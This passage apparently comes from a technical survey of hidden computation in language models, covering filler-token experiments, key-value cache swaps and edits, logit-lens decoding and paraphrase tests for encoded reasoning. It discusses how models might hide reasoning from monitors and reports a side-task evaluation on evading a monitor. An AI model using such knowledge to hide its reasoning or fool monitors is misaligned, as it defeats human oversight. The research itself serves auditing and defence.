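In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) chose tasks in which the model must find at least one value that it never writes. They worked mainly with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion).

One-fact addition asks the model to recall a number, such as an age at death, and add a given number to it. Two-fact addition asks for the sum of two atomic numbers. One question in the letter task asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so the hidden value is a name. The systems of equations give the model all the numbers it needs but also include irrelevant variables, so it has to follow the right definitions. In every task, the model saw five worked examples containing filler and then had to answer immediately.

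| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Systems of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

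For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues removed facts that the model could not reliably recall when asked for them alone. Failures on the remaining questions are therefore more likely to come from combining the fact with the addition than from failing to recall it.

Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, but scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on one-fact addition. Filler before the question gave no gain, but moving it there also changed the distance between question and answer, as in the tests on Claude Opus 4.5. With counting filler, 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on two-fact addition went from wrong to right, but others went from right to wrong, so the net gain was small.

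The researchers supplied the filler in these runs, but they also asked Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in text, to write its own before solving equations. It followed the format in 71 percent of 1,300 attempts. Its accuracy in those attempts was 28.7 percent without filler, 39.2 percent after writing 25 dots and 45.8 percent after counting to 25. A model can therefore benefit from filler it writes itself, given examples and an instruction to do so. The experiment does not show that a model would write filler unprompted.

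### What the swaps moved

For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact, and swapped the cached entries for 100 dots at every layer of DeepSeek V3. The donor answer rose from 96th to 11th place, and in 13 percent of pairs it became the model's answer. The rise also occurred with counting filler and with shorter rows of dots, and it grew with the length of the filler.

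A repeat of the test used 409 pairs of equation problems. Both problems in a pair ended with the same arithmetic, such as doubling the queried variable and subtracting 29, but the variable had different values. The donor answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and 6.4 percent of pairs gave a full swap.

These pairs correspond to the middle column of the table for Elizabeth and Kierkegaard. Because the last arithmetic step is the same in both runs, the result would be the same whether the swap copied a hidden value or a finished answer from the donor. The swaps show that information about the donor's problem reached the answer through the dots, but identifying which quantity it was requires other evidence.

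Some of that evidence comes from the logit lens, which treats a hidden vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one, passing it through the model's last normalization and output matrix to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "74" is the most probable token at a filler dot in a question about tungsten, the vector there contains the atomic number in a form close to the model's own output. On two-fact addition, the first atomic number appeared mostly at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer, in the last layers.

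Brauer and colleagues used this layout to choose smaller swaps. With 50 dots, the filler region has 53 token positions. They marked a position as holding the first number if, in over 15 percent of examples, the lens ranked that number above all others there at one or more layers. Twelve positions qualified for the first number and 16 for the second. Donor and recipient shared one element and differed in the other. For example, if the recipient's question is tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6 = 80) and the donor's is silicon plus carbon (14 + 6 = 20), only the first number differs.

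| Number that differs | Positions swapped | Places gained by the donor answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (405 pairs, starting rank 88) | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| | The 12 marked positions | 65 | 4.4% |
| | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second (436 pairs, starting rank 90) | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| | The 16 marked positions | 49 | 1.1% |
| | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first number, swapping the entries at 12 positions recovers 93 percent of the shift in rank, while swapping those at the other 41 has little effect. This is the most persuasive swap result because, if general damage caused the shift, swapping 41 sets of entries should shift the rank more than swapping 12. The result also confirms that the lens found positions that matter to the answer, which a readout alone could not show.

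But the share recovered depends on the measure. Measured by full swaps, the 12 positions account for 4.4 of 7.4 percentage points, or about 60 percent of the effect. The figure for the second number is about 40 percent. These percentages are rough because they rest on a few dozen pairs at most, but they suggest that the remaining positions help to complete a swap even though they do little by themselves. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar spread when they copied hidden vectors between two kinds of filler in Qwen3-235B, where a single position was not enough to transfer the benefit. A researcher who swaps one dot at a time could therefore easily miss the channel.

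### Why most answers do not flip

The rise of the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place is hard to explain as disruption. With the number to add fixed, the facts allow about a hundred sums, and a model that could no longer use the fact would usually rank the donor's sum near the middle. This estimate is crude because some ages are far more common than others. Scoring the answers of unrelated donors would give a measured baseline. Even so, the shift is good evidence that the dots pass problem-specific information to later tokens. It is weaker evidence that the dots usually determine the answer, because the model did not give the donor's answer in 87 percent of one-fact pairs.

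The recipient's question stays in the cache, so the model has a second source for its answer. Brauer and colleagues found that about 18 percent of the answer position's attention at layer 40 went to the 100 dots, far more than to the question. But a small share of attention can still carry a name, and DeepSeek V3 answers 54 percent of these questions with no dots at all, so in many pairs it can presumably work out the recipient's answer directly and override the donor's value. Full swaps were more common, at 22 percent, when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the recipient question wrongly. This fits with two competing sources, though the interval is wide (15 to 32 percent).

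Information from the recipient's own dots can also bypass the swap through the tokens after them. A prompt in these experiments ends with an "Answer:" label. If the recipient's prefill includes that label and the researcher keeps its cached entries, those entries preserve whatever the model had already drawn from the recipient's dots, and the answer token can attend to them. Recomputing the label after the splice prevents this.

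A swap can also fail because the donor run has no correct value to transfer. DeepSeek V3 gets about 28 percent of one-fact questions wrong even with filler, and those runs may carry a wrong value or none. Testing only donors that the model answers correctly removes this source of failure. In the two-fact experiment, the model had answered both questions in every pair correctly, and full swaps were still rare, so failed donors cannot fully explain why swaps fail.

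Finally, a partial replacement can change the answer by giving the model conflicting information. In the equation pairs, the swap changed the recipient's answer 34.7 percent of the time, to the donor's answer in 6.4 percent of pairs and to something else in about 28 percent. The recipient's question and the donor's dots come from incompatible problems, and a model that draws on both may produce a number that fits neither. Swapping in entries from an unrelated problem would show how many of those changes come from the conflict alone.

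Combining a swap with a mask could distinguish these explanations. After the swap, the researcher blocks the answer position and the label from reading the recipient's question. If full swaps then become common, the direct route from the question was preventing them. If the answers become unrelated numbers, the dots probably lack some of the information the model needs, or the mask itself has disrupted the model. Running the same mask without a swap distinguishes these last two possibilities, because a model that can still answer the recipient's question has enough information in its dots.

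### Reading the hidden values without labels

The heatmaps behind the two-fact swaps require the correct intermediate values, which an auditor would not have. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that works from hidden vectors alone, with no training and no answer key:

1. Record the hidden vector at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the model, and subtract each token's average probability over many examples at the same layer and position. This removes tokens that the format produces every time.
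3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
4. Give those tokens to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or concepts the first model was working with. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

In one example, the list starts with the Chinese character for boron and includes "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np". Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium has 93, so a reader can guess the question as well as the hidden values. The next table shows how often the procedure's top two guesses included the hidden value, or both values in two-fact addition, counting only correctly answered questions. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

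| Task and model | Top two tokens, no judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

To check whether the judge was guessing from the type of task, the researchers gave it lists from other questions, and its accuracy fell to about 1 percent or less on the addition tasks. When they removed every token except the numbers from the two-fact lists, Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 dropped from 82 to 36 percent, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it dropped to 39 percent.

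The judge therefore uses element names to pick out the right numbers. But those names are in the question, so a name over a row of dots may be copied from visible text. The 82 percent for two-fact addition measures how well an auditor can identify the problem's values from the hidden vectors, and it overstates how often the atomic numbers themselves stand out. The equations give cleaner evidence of calculation, because their variable names are nonsense and the judge adds nothing. Simple copying would favour the given number, but that number was among the top two number tokens in only 2 percent of cases, while the variable the model calculated from it was among them in 82 percent.

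The lens results also suggest that the dots in the equation swaps did not mostly hold a copy of the given number, since the lens should have found it more often if they did. It is harder to rule out that the swaps transferred the finished answer. That answer was among the top two tokens in 22 percent of cases and the top ten in 80 percent, so the dots' hidden vectors often contain the answer as well as the variable behind it. Testing pairs with different final arithmetic would show whether the swaps transferred the answer or the variable.

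The lens can also show where a calculation fails. When DeepSeek V3 answered a two-fact question correctly with ten dots, the sum was among the lens's top two number tokens 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent when it answered wrongly. Both atomic numbers were still easy to find in the wrong cases, so the model had apparently recalled the facts but failed to add them. For wrong answers about capitals, the city's name was itself harder to recover, which suggests that recall failed in some cases.

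Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. In a chain of thought, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden vectors just before the model wrote it. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered without filler, but were spread over more positions. On this task, the dots seem to serve more as extra room for the usual calculation than as a silent chain of thought. This is consistent with the limit on opaque serial depth, though Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is visual and covers one task.

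The researchers ran most of the internal analyses on copies of the models compressed to 4-bit weights. When they repeated the two-fact readout on DeepSeek V3 with the original 8-bit weights, the results were similar. Sonnet recovered both numbers in 87 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the 4-bit copy.

The decoding results apply to tasks with a discrete hidden value that has a name, such as a number, an element or a city. The lens outputs only vocabulary tokens, so it may miss a probability distribution or a vague intention, and it cannot detect a calculation that takes place in the attention pattern. Although the procedure is described as working "without labels", it still needs background information. Subtracting the average takes many examples in the same format, and for two-fact addition the judge is told that there are two numbers to find. An auditor with a single odd transcript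 would have neither the examples nor that hint.

Brauer and colleagues also restrict their claims to conditions without an adversary, where the models had no incentive to hide anything. They leave open whether the method would work on a model trained to spread its calculation out or make it resemble harmless activity. The lens could fail on such a model even if the model still depended on its dots. A swap could still expose that dependence, because it does not require the stored content to resemble words, but only if the researcher can guess which value to vary.

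## Editing entries and finding which ones carry the effect

A swap brings in everything that differs between two runs. An edit is narrower because the researcher adds one chosen vector to the cache entries at earlier positions and leaves the text unchanged. Prefilling the text would not produce the edited entries, so the visible words can't account for any change in the later output. However, because the researcher added the information, an edit can show that later tokens can use a certain kind of stored state, but not that the model stores it in ordinary use.

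### Adding a direction

Researchers usually get the added vector by contrasting prompts. For "bread", they can record the model's hidden vector as it reads a request to talk about bread, then subtract the average hidden vector for similar requests about other things. The edit replaces the hidden vector $h$ at the chosen positions with $h+\alpha u$, where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. This changes the keys and values at those positions in every higher layer, and the entries of any token the model processes after the edit.

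Adding $u$ to the stored values of one attention head has a more limited effect. The keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. If a later position gives weight $w_j$ to each edited position $j$ in a set $S$, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta=\alpha\Big(\sum_{j\in S}w_j\Big)u.$$

If a head puts a total attention weight of 0.1 on the edited positions and the edit has a strength of 8, the head's output moves by $0.8u$. A null result at low strength may therefore mean only that the head barely attends to those positions. Very high strengths can make the model incoherent, so researchers test a range and check that the model can still perform a simple task, such as repeating the text.

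Researchers who edit cache entries also need to test random directions of the same length, to measure how much of the effect any disturbance would produce. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it detected an injected thought. At strength 2 and the best layer, the model reported one and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

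### Did the model mean to say it?

Another of Lindsey's experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, tests whether later tokens use state from before a reply. The user shows Claude a sentence and asks which word comes to mind. The researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply, and the user then asks whether Claude meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude normally calls it an accident. When Lindsey added the direction for "bread" to the hidden vectors over the sentence, before the reply, Claude called the word an accident less often. It sometimes also invented a reason for thinking of bread.

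The experiment used 50 sentence-word pairs and strengths from 1 to 16. One control added the direction for a different word. Another added the matching direction after the reply, over the follow-up question, and did not produce a similar effect. This is evidence against the explanation that any increase in the prominence of bread makes the model more willing to accept the word. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway up Opus 4.1. Editing the layer about two-thirds of the way up, which worked best in the other experiments, was ineffective here.

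The model's judgement of its reply therefore depends partly on state stored before that reply. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier prediction of what it would say, which is still in the cache. But the edit covered the sentence, so the model may instead have treated the sentence as related to bread and concluded afresh that "bread" was a natural response. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, which shows that the words survived, but their associations may still have changed.

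The edited sentence also influenced the entries of later tokens, including those of the reply. To find out which entries matter, a researcher could restore the original entries at the sentence while keeping the altered ones at the reply, then do the reverse.

### Removing the edit before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) similarly separated the edit from the question. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while building the cache for a fixed first exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The transcript was the same with and without the injection.

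With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a text explaining how information can travel through the cache, injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Testing only the plain prompt would have missed nearly all of the effect. In the logit lens, the signal emerged around layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A channel can therefore affect the model's later computation without changing its answer much.

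Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. Injection barely changed answers to simple factual questions, but it raised "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the rise on the main question could therefore reflect uncertainty rather than detection.

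Asking which concept was injected gives better evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed nine concepts in shuffled order and had the model answer with a number, so a tendency to say the concept's word would not produce the correct answer. Perfect identification would carry $\log_2 9=3.17$ bits. At layer 62, the logit lens recovered up to 1.66 bits, depending on the prompt. With the best prompt, it identified programming 99.9 percent of the time but never cats or bread.

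Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argue that models detect that something is unusual largely regardless of what it is. They also object that reading out the concept shows only that the injected state persists, not that the model recognises it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, which matters for claims about introspection. Persistence is still enough to establish a cache channel, because information absent from the text has reached later computation.

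Unusual words in the text do not seem to have the same effect as an injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could say which of several earlier words had received an injection. When the researchers replaced a word with the concept word or a random one, without injecting anything, the models identified its position in only 0.87 to 11.13 percent of trials.

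A model's own report is a poor detector, because a changed cache can alter the model's answers while the model hardly reports it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also built the first part of the cache with a copy of the model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, then continued with the original. "Yes" rose by only 0.8 points on questions about the intervention, but by 11.9 points on ambiguous questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

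### The balls problem

Ding and colleagues designed SCIT, the Suffix Cache Interchange Test, to find which part of the stored state carries the effect. Their main model, CODI-GPT2, is a 12-layer GPT-2 trained to take six reasoning steps before it answers. Each step feeds a hidden vector back into the model instead of writing a token, so it adds a cache entry with no corresponding text.

In the earlier example of Alice's red and blue balls, the recipient's answer is 7 − 2 + 8 = 13. The researcher copies the reasoning entries from a donor run with 11 red balls left into the recipient's cache. This should change the answer to 11 + 8 = 19, so the researcher checks whether 19 is now a more likely answer than 13. In the main tests, the donor problem also has 8 blue balls, so the donor's answer is 19 too. Success could therefore mean that the swap moved the red count, the finished answer or the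 whole calculation.

Other donors help separate these possibilities. The sums in the table are examples. The last column shows how often 19 scored highest among a few fixed candidate answers.

| Donor | Illustration | What it shares with the exact donor | 19 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13 − 2 + 8 = 19 | Everything | 98.8% |
| Same answer | 12 − 3 + 10 = 19 | Only the answer | 40.0% |
| Partial variable | 16 − 5 + 8 = 19 | Remaining red balls, blue balls and answer | 32.5% |
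| Same intermediate | 14 − 3 + 5 = 16 | Only the remaining red balls | 17.5% |

With four candidates, guessing would win about 25 percent of the time, and in a similar run random donors won 35 percent. The same-answer donor did little better, so the swap did not simply copy a finished answer. More surprisingly, the partial-variable donor did no better than a random one, even though it has the right red count, blue count and answer.

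The entries therefore do not seem to hold "11" in a form that the model can reuse in any problem. Ding and colleagues call their content context-bound because it transfers only when the full set of numbers matches. Donors with the same numbers but about books or coins worked almost perfectly, so the wording matters little. The swap changes 13 to 19, but the controls don't fit the simple account in which the model picks up a red count and adds its own blue balls.

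Free generation shows the contrast more clearly than scoring a short list of candidates, because scoring always ranks one of them first, even when the model would have written something else. On 60 balls problems, the model wrote the target answer 97 percent of the time with exact donors, 5 percent with random donors and never with partial-variable donors.

### Keys, values and the current hidden state

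SCIT also lets the researcher choose whether to copy the reasoning entries, the prompt entries or the whole cache, whether to copy keys, values or both, and whether to include the hidden vector that the model is about to use. The table gives results for CODI-GPT2 at the last two reasoning steps.

| Copied from the exact donor | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current hidden vector only | 25% | 0% |
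| Keys of the reasoning entries | 0% | 0% |
| Values of the reasoning entries | 75% | 100% |
| Keys and values | 58% | 100% |
| Values and current hidden vector | 100% | 100% |

At the last step, swapping the cached values is enough to produce the effect. One step earlier, the current hidden vector still holds some of the relevant information, so swapping only the cache has a weaker effect. A researcher who tests only one step could misjudge where the information is.

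Ding and colleagues then tested which layers, reasoning entries and attention heads carried the effect. They numbered the layers from 0 and also copied the current hidden vector, which has no effect by itself at the last step. On the balls problems, values from layers 8 to 11 gave the donor answer 99.6 percent of the time. Layers 8 and 9 alone gave it 88.3 percent of the time, layers 10 and 11 gave it 2.9 percent, and layers 0 to 7 gave it 0.8 percent. Replacing only the last reasoning entry worked in 20 percent of cases, but replacing the last three or more worked in at least 98 percent. The information was also spread over several attention heads, and no single head was enough to transfer the answer. The eight most important heads transferred it 97 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for eight random heads.

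Copying values without keys creates a state that the model never produces. For a later query $q$, attention now computes

$$\sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j^{\text{recipient}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)v_j^{\text{donor}},$$

so the recipient's keys set the weights for the donor's content. In an ordinary run, each key and value come from the same hidden vector. GPT-2's hidden vector has 768 numbers, and so do the keys of all heads in a layer taken together. If the key matrix is invertible, the keys determine the normalised hidden vector, which in turn determines the values. The recipient's keys can then occur only with the recipient's values. The mismatch also extends across layers, because different values lower down would normally have led to different keys higher up.

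Such a splice can still be informative. If copying values alone works, the donor's content is usable under the recipient's attention weights. A failure when copying keys alone is weaker evidence, because new keys can only remix the values the recipient already has, and those may not include what the donor answer requires. Ding and colleagues therefore conclude that keys are insufficient rather than irrelevant, and they also test swaps that keep each key with its own value.

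### Matched corruption and the thresholds

A swap tests sufficiency, or whether copying certain entries is enough to produce the donor's answer. To test necessity, researchers damage the recipient's own entries and check whether it loses its original answer. Ding and colleagues do this by matched corruption, replacing the entries with those from a random problem that has the same template, number range and reasoning step. Because the replacements are ordinary entries, this avoids much of the side damage that zeroing causes.

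Once a model passes the 0.80 accuracy check, SCIT applies two rules. A set of entries counts as sufficient if the donor answer's win rate is at least 0.80 and the main competing part of the cache reaches no more than 0.25, about the rate expected from guessing among four answers. It counts as necessary if corrupting it lowers the recipient answer's win rate by at least 0.50 and similar damage elsewhere does not. These are reporting rules rather than statistical tests. Varying the accuracy and sufficiency thresholds changed none of the classifications in the 12 larger comparisons the researchers checked.

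In CODI-GPT2, corrupting the values in layers 8 to 11 cut the recipient answer's win rate to 0.21. Corrupting the keys in those layers, or the values in lower layers, left it at 1.00. Calling the layer 8 to 11 values "necessary" may be too strong, because a random donor adds conflicting information as well as removing the original. The test shows that the model follows these entries when they conflict with the prompt, but it might still solve the problem from the prompt if they were blank. Replacing them with neutral entries, of the kind used to blank a prompt, would test this more directly.

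The second checkpoint, a GPT-2 model that Ding and colleagues trained in the style of another method, Sim-CoT, passes the sufficiency test but falls short on the necessity test. Corruption lowers its win rate by only about 0.39, to 0.61. This model relies more on the current hidden vector. In free generation, copying the late values alone produced the donor answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent when the hidden vector was also copied.

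Even for CODI-GPT2, the location of the effect varies between models trained in the same style. Three new models chose the right answer 94 to 99 percent of the time, but swapping the values in layers 8 and 9 transferred the donor answer in only 5 to 14 percent of cases. Swapping the whole cache worked 87 to 91 percent of the time, while swapping only the reasoning entries or only the prompt entries worked at most 43 percent of the time. A researcher who tested each part separately and required an 80 percent success rate would have found no carrier, even though the whole cache clearly had an effect.

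### In larger models the effect moves to the prompt

Ding and colleagues also tested Llama models with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, adapted to reason in continuous vectors. In the 1B model, swapping the reasoning entries still transferred the answers to arithmetic problems every time. In the 8B model, the same swap never transferred them, while swapping the prompt entries always did. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored close to chance on the tasks, so the researchers drew no conclusion about its mechanism.

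The 8B result locates the effect but does not reveal a hidden channel. The donor and recipient prompts contain different numbers, so swapping their entries also swaps the visible facts. Even entries from a random, unmatched prompt made the model choose that prompt's answer. Swapping reasoning entries in the GPT-2 models avoids this problem because those positions have no text.

Two further tests suggest that the 8B model hardly uses its continuous steps on these tasks. Scoring the candidate answers before the reasoning began already gave the right choice on every two-step arithmetic problem. Zeroing the reasoning entries afterwards left accuracy at 100 percent, while zeroing the prompt entries reduced it to 42 percent. The tests do not show whether the model works out the answer while reading the prompt or at the end, from the numbers in the prompt.

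Auditors can't conclude that a model uses a reasoning stage people can't read just because it has one. A null result at that stage also doesn't rule out hidden work at the prompt.

### Moving hidden vectors out of written reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) applied a similar intervention to ordinary written reasoning in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step and saved the hidden vector of every token the models wrote. They then asked each model the same question again, with an instruction to state only the answer. At one layer, they replaced the hidden vector at the last prompt position with one saved from the written reasoning, and let the model continue. This patch changes the current computation as well as the cache entries at that position in higher layers, so it is broader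 than a cache swap.

Without a patch, the direct runs were correct 8.7 percent of the time for Llama and 19.8 percent for Qwen. At least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5 percent of the questions with Llama and 99.7 percent with Qwen. For Llama, this included 205 of the 211 questions it had got wrong with written reasoning.

Those headline figures count a question as a success if any one of a very large number of patches worked. In a sample of 100 questions, about 65,000 patches succeeded, or 650 per question. At success rates of 20 to 30 percent, that implies two to three thousand patches tried per question. If 2,000 independent patches each had a 0.3 percent chance of success, 99.8 percent of questions would have at least one success. The success rate of individual patches is more informative. For Llama, it was 19.6 percent in the early layers and about 30 percent in the middle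 and late ones.

A control with random vectors shows that the content of the patch matters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors behind successful Llama patches with random ones of the same length, 20.7 percent still led to the correct answer. They attribute the successes that random vectors did not reproduce to task-solving information in the original vectors. But the original vectors might carry something more general, such as a tendency to write out the reasoning. That could be enough, since the question is still in the prompt and Llama solves 84.6 percent of these problems when it reasons in text.

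Several results fit that explanation. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for the last quarter, although intermediate results accumulate as the reasoning goes on. Vectors from verbs succeeded 41.8 percent of the time, and vectors from the results of calculations only 19.2 percent. Llama was correct 62.5 percent of the time when the patch led it to write a full solution, but 10.8 percent of the time when it gave only a final answer, which is hardly more than without a patch.

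Late tokens seem to carry some of the answer itself. When patching produced only a final answer, that answer was correct 15.3 percent of the time for vectors from the last quarter of the reasoning and about 9 percent for vectors from earlier quarters. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, vectors from the last quarter also recovered the most questions, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

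Patching in a vector from the reasoning on a different question would help separate the two explanations. If the model wrote out a correct solution just as often, the patch would be transferring a way of responding. If the model failed to do so, or shifted towards the other question's numbers, the vector would be carrying information about the problem. Limiting the output to a bare answer would make the test stricter, because the model could no longer solve the problem in visible text after the patch.

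## Paraphrasing the text and regenerating

Cache swaps and edits don't change the words, so they cannot reveal a code in the wording. A paraphrase can test for such a code, because if later steps depend on how the model phrased earlier ones, a thorough paraphrase should lower accuracy.

The available designs treat the words and the cache differently.

| Design | What happens to the words | What happens to the cache |
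|---|---|---|
| Reword all the reasoning and let the same model continue | A paraphraser replaces every sentence. | The new wording replaces the old, and the model prefills new entries for it. |
| Reword the opening and regenerate the rest | A paraphraser replaces the opening, and the model writes the rest afresh. | The opening's entries come from prefill and the rest from decoding. |
| Train copies on original and on reworded reasoning | Each copy writes its own reasoning in the style it has learned. | Each copy builds its own cache as it writes. Nothing remains of the original run's entries. |

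When the same model continues, the question's entries stay as they were, because the question comes before the reworded text.

### Rewording the model's own reasoning

Rewording a complete chain of thought is usually a poor test. The last steps tend to state the answer, and a faithful paraphrase keeps it, so the model only has to copy it. For this reason, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reworded only the opening. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. A language model reworded the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the chat model finished the reasoning from the paraphrase and chose an answer. The paraphraser did not see the question, which made it less likely to add reasoning that led to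 the right choice.

Accuracy closely matched that of the original reasoning on almost all tasks, no matter how much of the opening the paraphraser had replaced. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the gains from reasoning were unlikely to come from information encoded in its phrasing.

Reasoning raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but changed it by between −4.7 and +4.4 points on the other seven tasks. On those seven, even a code responsible for the whole benefit would have been hard to detect. The model also writes the remaining sentences itself after the paraphrase, so if it had a code, it could start using it again immediately.

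Rewording each paragraph as soon as the model has written it would close that gap. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, propose paraphrasing at several points in a chain of thought as a defence against hidden reasoning. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the best encodings they could build to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte of text, enough to pick one of eight options. At that rate, ten kilobytes would carry 30 bits, enough to pick one number from about a billion, so a low rate is less reassuring for long reasoning that nobody interrupts. The limit also applies only to the encodings they tested, and a model could conceivably find a better one.

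In the paragraph-by-paragraph version, the serving software must delete the old paragraph's cache entries and prefill the paraphrase before the model continues. If the software changes only the displayed transcript, the model continues from its original wording and the test detects nothing.

### Training copies on reworded reasoning

Paraphrase-and-distil avoids interrupting the model. Fabien Roger introduced it in 2025 at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It works as follows:

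1. Collect chains of thought that led the model to correct answers.
2. Have another model reword them.
3. Take two copies of the base model, the network as it was before it learned to reason at length. Fine-tune one copy on the original texts and the other on the reworded ones.
4. Let both copies solve new problems from start to finish, and compare their accuracy.

If the original model relied on a code that the paraphrase removes, the copy trained on paraphrased text should do worse than the other copy. The final test involves no paraphrasing, so neither copy has to continue from altered text.

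Roger used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He told the paraphraser to follow standard formatting rules and sampled its output at temperature 1 to make patterns in the original wording less likely to carry over. He dropped the roughly 10 percent of texts whose length changed by more than a quarter. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two copies had very similar accuracy over 1,500 answers each. Four weaker base models scored much lower, but did about as well with reworded reasoning as with the original. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics.

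He also put a rough number on what the test could have missed. Let $g$ be the difference in accuracy between the two copies and $f$ the share of a code's benefit that the paraphrase destroys. The code's full contribution is then

$$\frac{g}{f}.$$

After reading the paraphrases, Roger thought they must have broken at least 20 percent of any link between wording and later reasoning. Using $f=0.2$, he estimated that this link contributed at most about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points between the copies. Reasoning as a whole contributed more than 50 points on these problems.

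Sampling error loosens this bound. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference between them has one of about 1.4 if we treat the copies as independent. The real error is probably smaller, because both copies answered the same questions. Using 1.4, a true gap of 4 points would fit the data, and with $f=0.2$ it would allow a contribution of 20 points. The bound also depends on a value of $f$ that was judged rather than measured, and on the assumption that a code loses its benefit in proportion to the damage. Even so, 20 points is well under half of what reasoning added. Roger said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, since most of the reasoning could then be encoded.

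Anthropic repeated the procedure in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The original texts came from an earlier version of Opus 4.6. The paraphraser was based on Claude Sonnet 4 and used a new prompt, because the previous paraphraser had more often repeated large chunks of the original text. The two copies again performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that information lost in the paraphrase had not meaningfully contributed to performance, and that people can therefore probably understand most of what the model uses from its reasoning on mathematics. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a paraphraser can preserve something that a human reader would overlook.

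Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a newer run of the test. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of that card, the copies had nearly identical accuracy on mathematics, about 86.4 percent on a single attempt.

All these results concern mathematics, where reasoning in text helps a lot and a model has no obvious reason to hide its steps. In other tasks in the Opus 4.6 evaluation, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 26 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic could not say whether the newer model had left the side task out or referred to it in a less suspicious way, and a paraphrase test on mathematics does not help answer that question.

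### Hidden computation survives rewording

Paraphrasing replaces any code in the wording, but the model can still do hidden computation over the new text. It prefills the paraphrase with the question in view and computes new key-value entries. In the number-base problem from Memento, a model that adds 21 and 49 while reading the summary can add them again while reading a paraphrase, so its score stays the same.

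An unchanged score after rewording does not rule out a cache channel. Swaps have confirmed such a channel in filler tokens, and in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally as filler. Replacing the dots with the alphabet would therefore change every visible token but hardly affect the score.

Paraphrase-and-distil has the same limitation. Each copy computes key-value entries over whatever text it writes, so if hidden work contributes to accuracy, both copies can do it.

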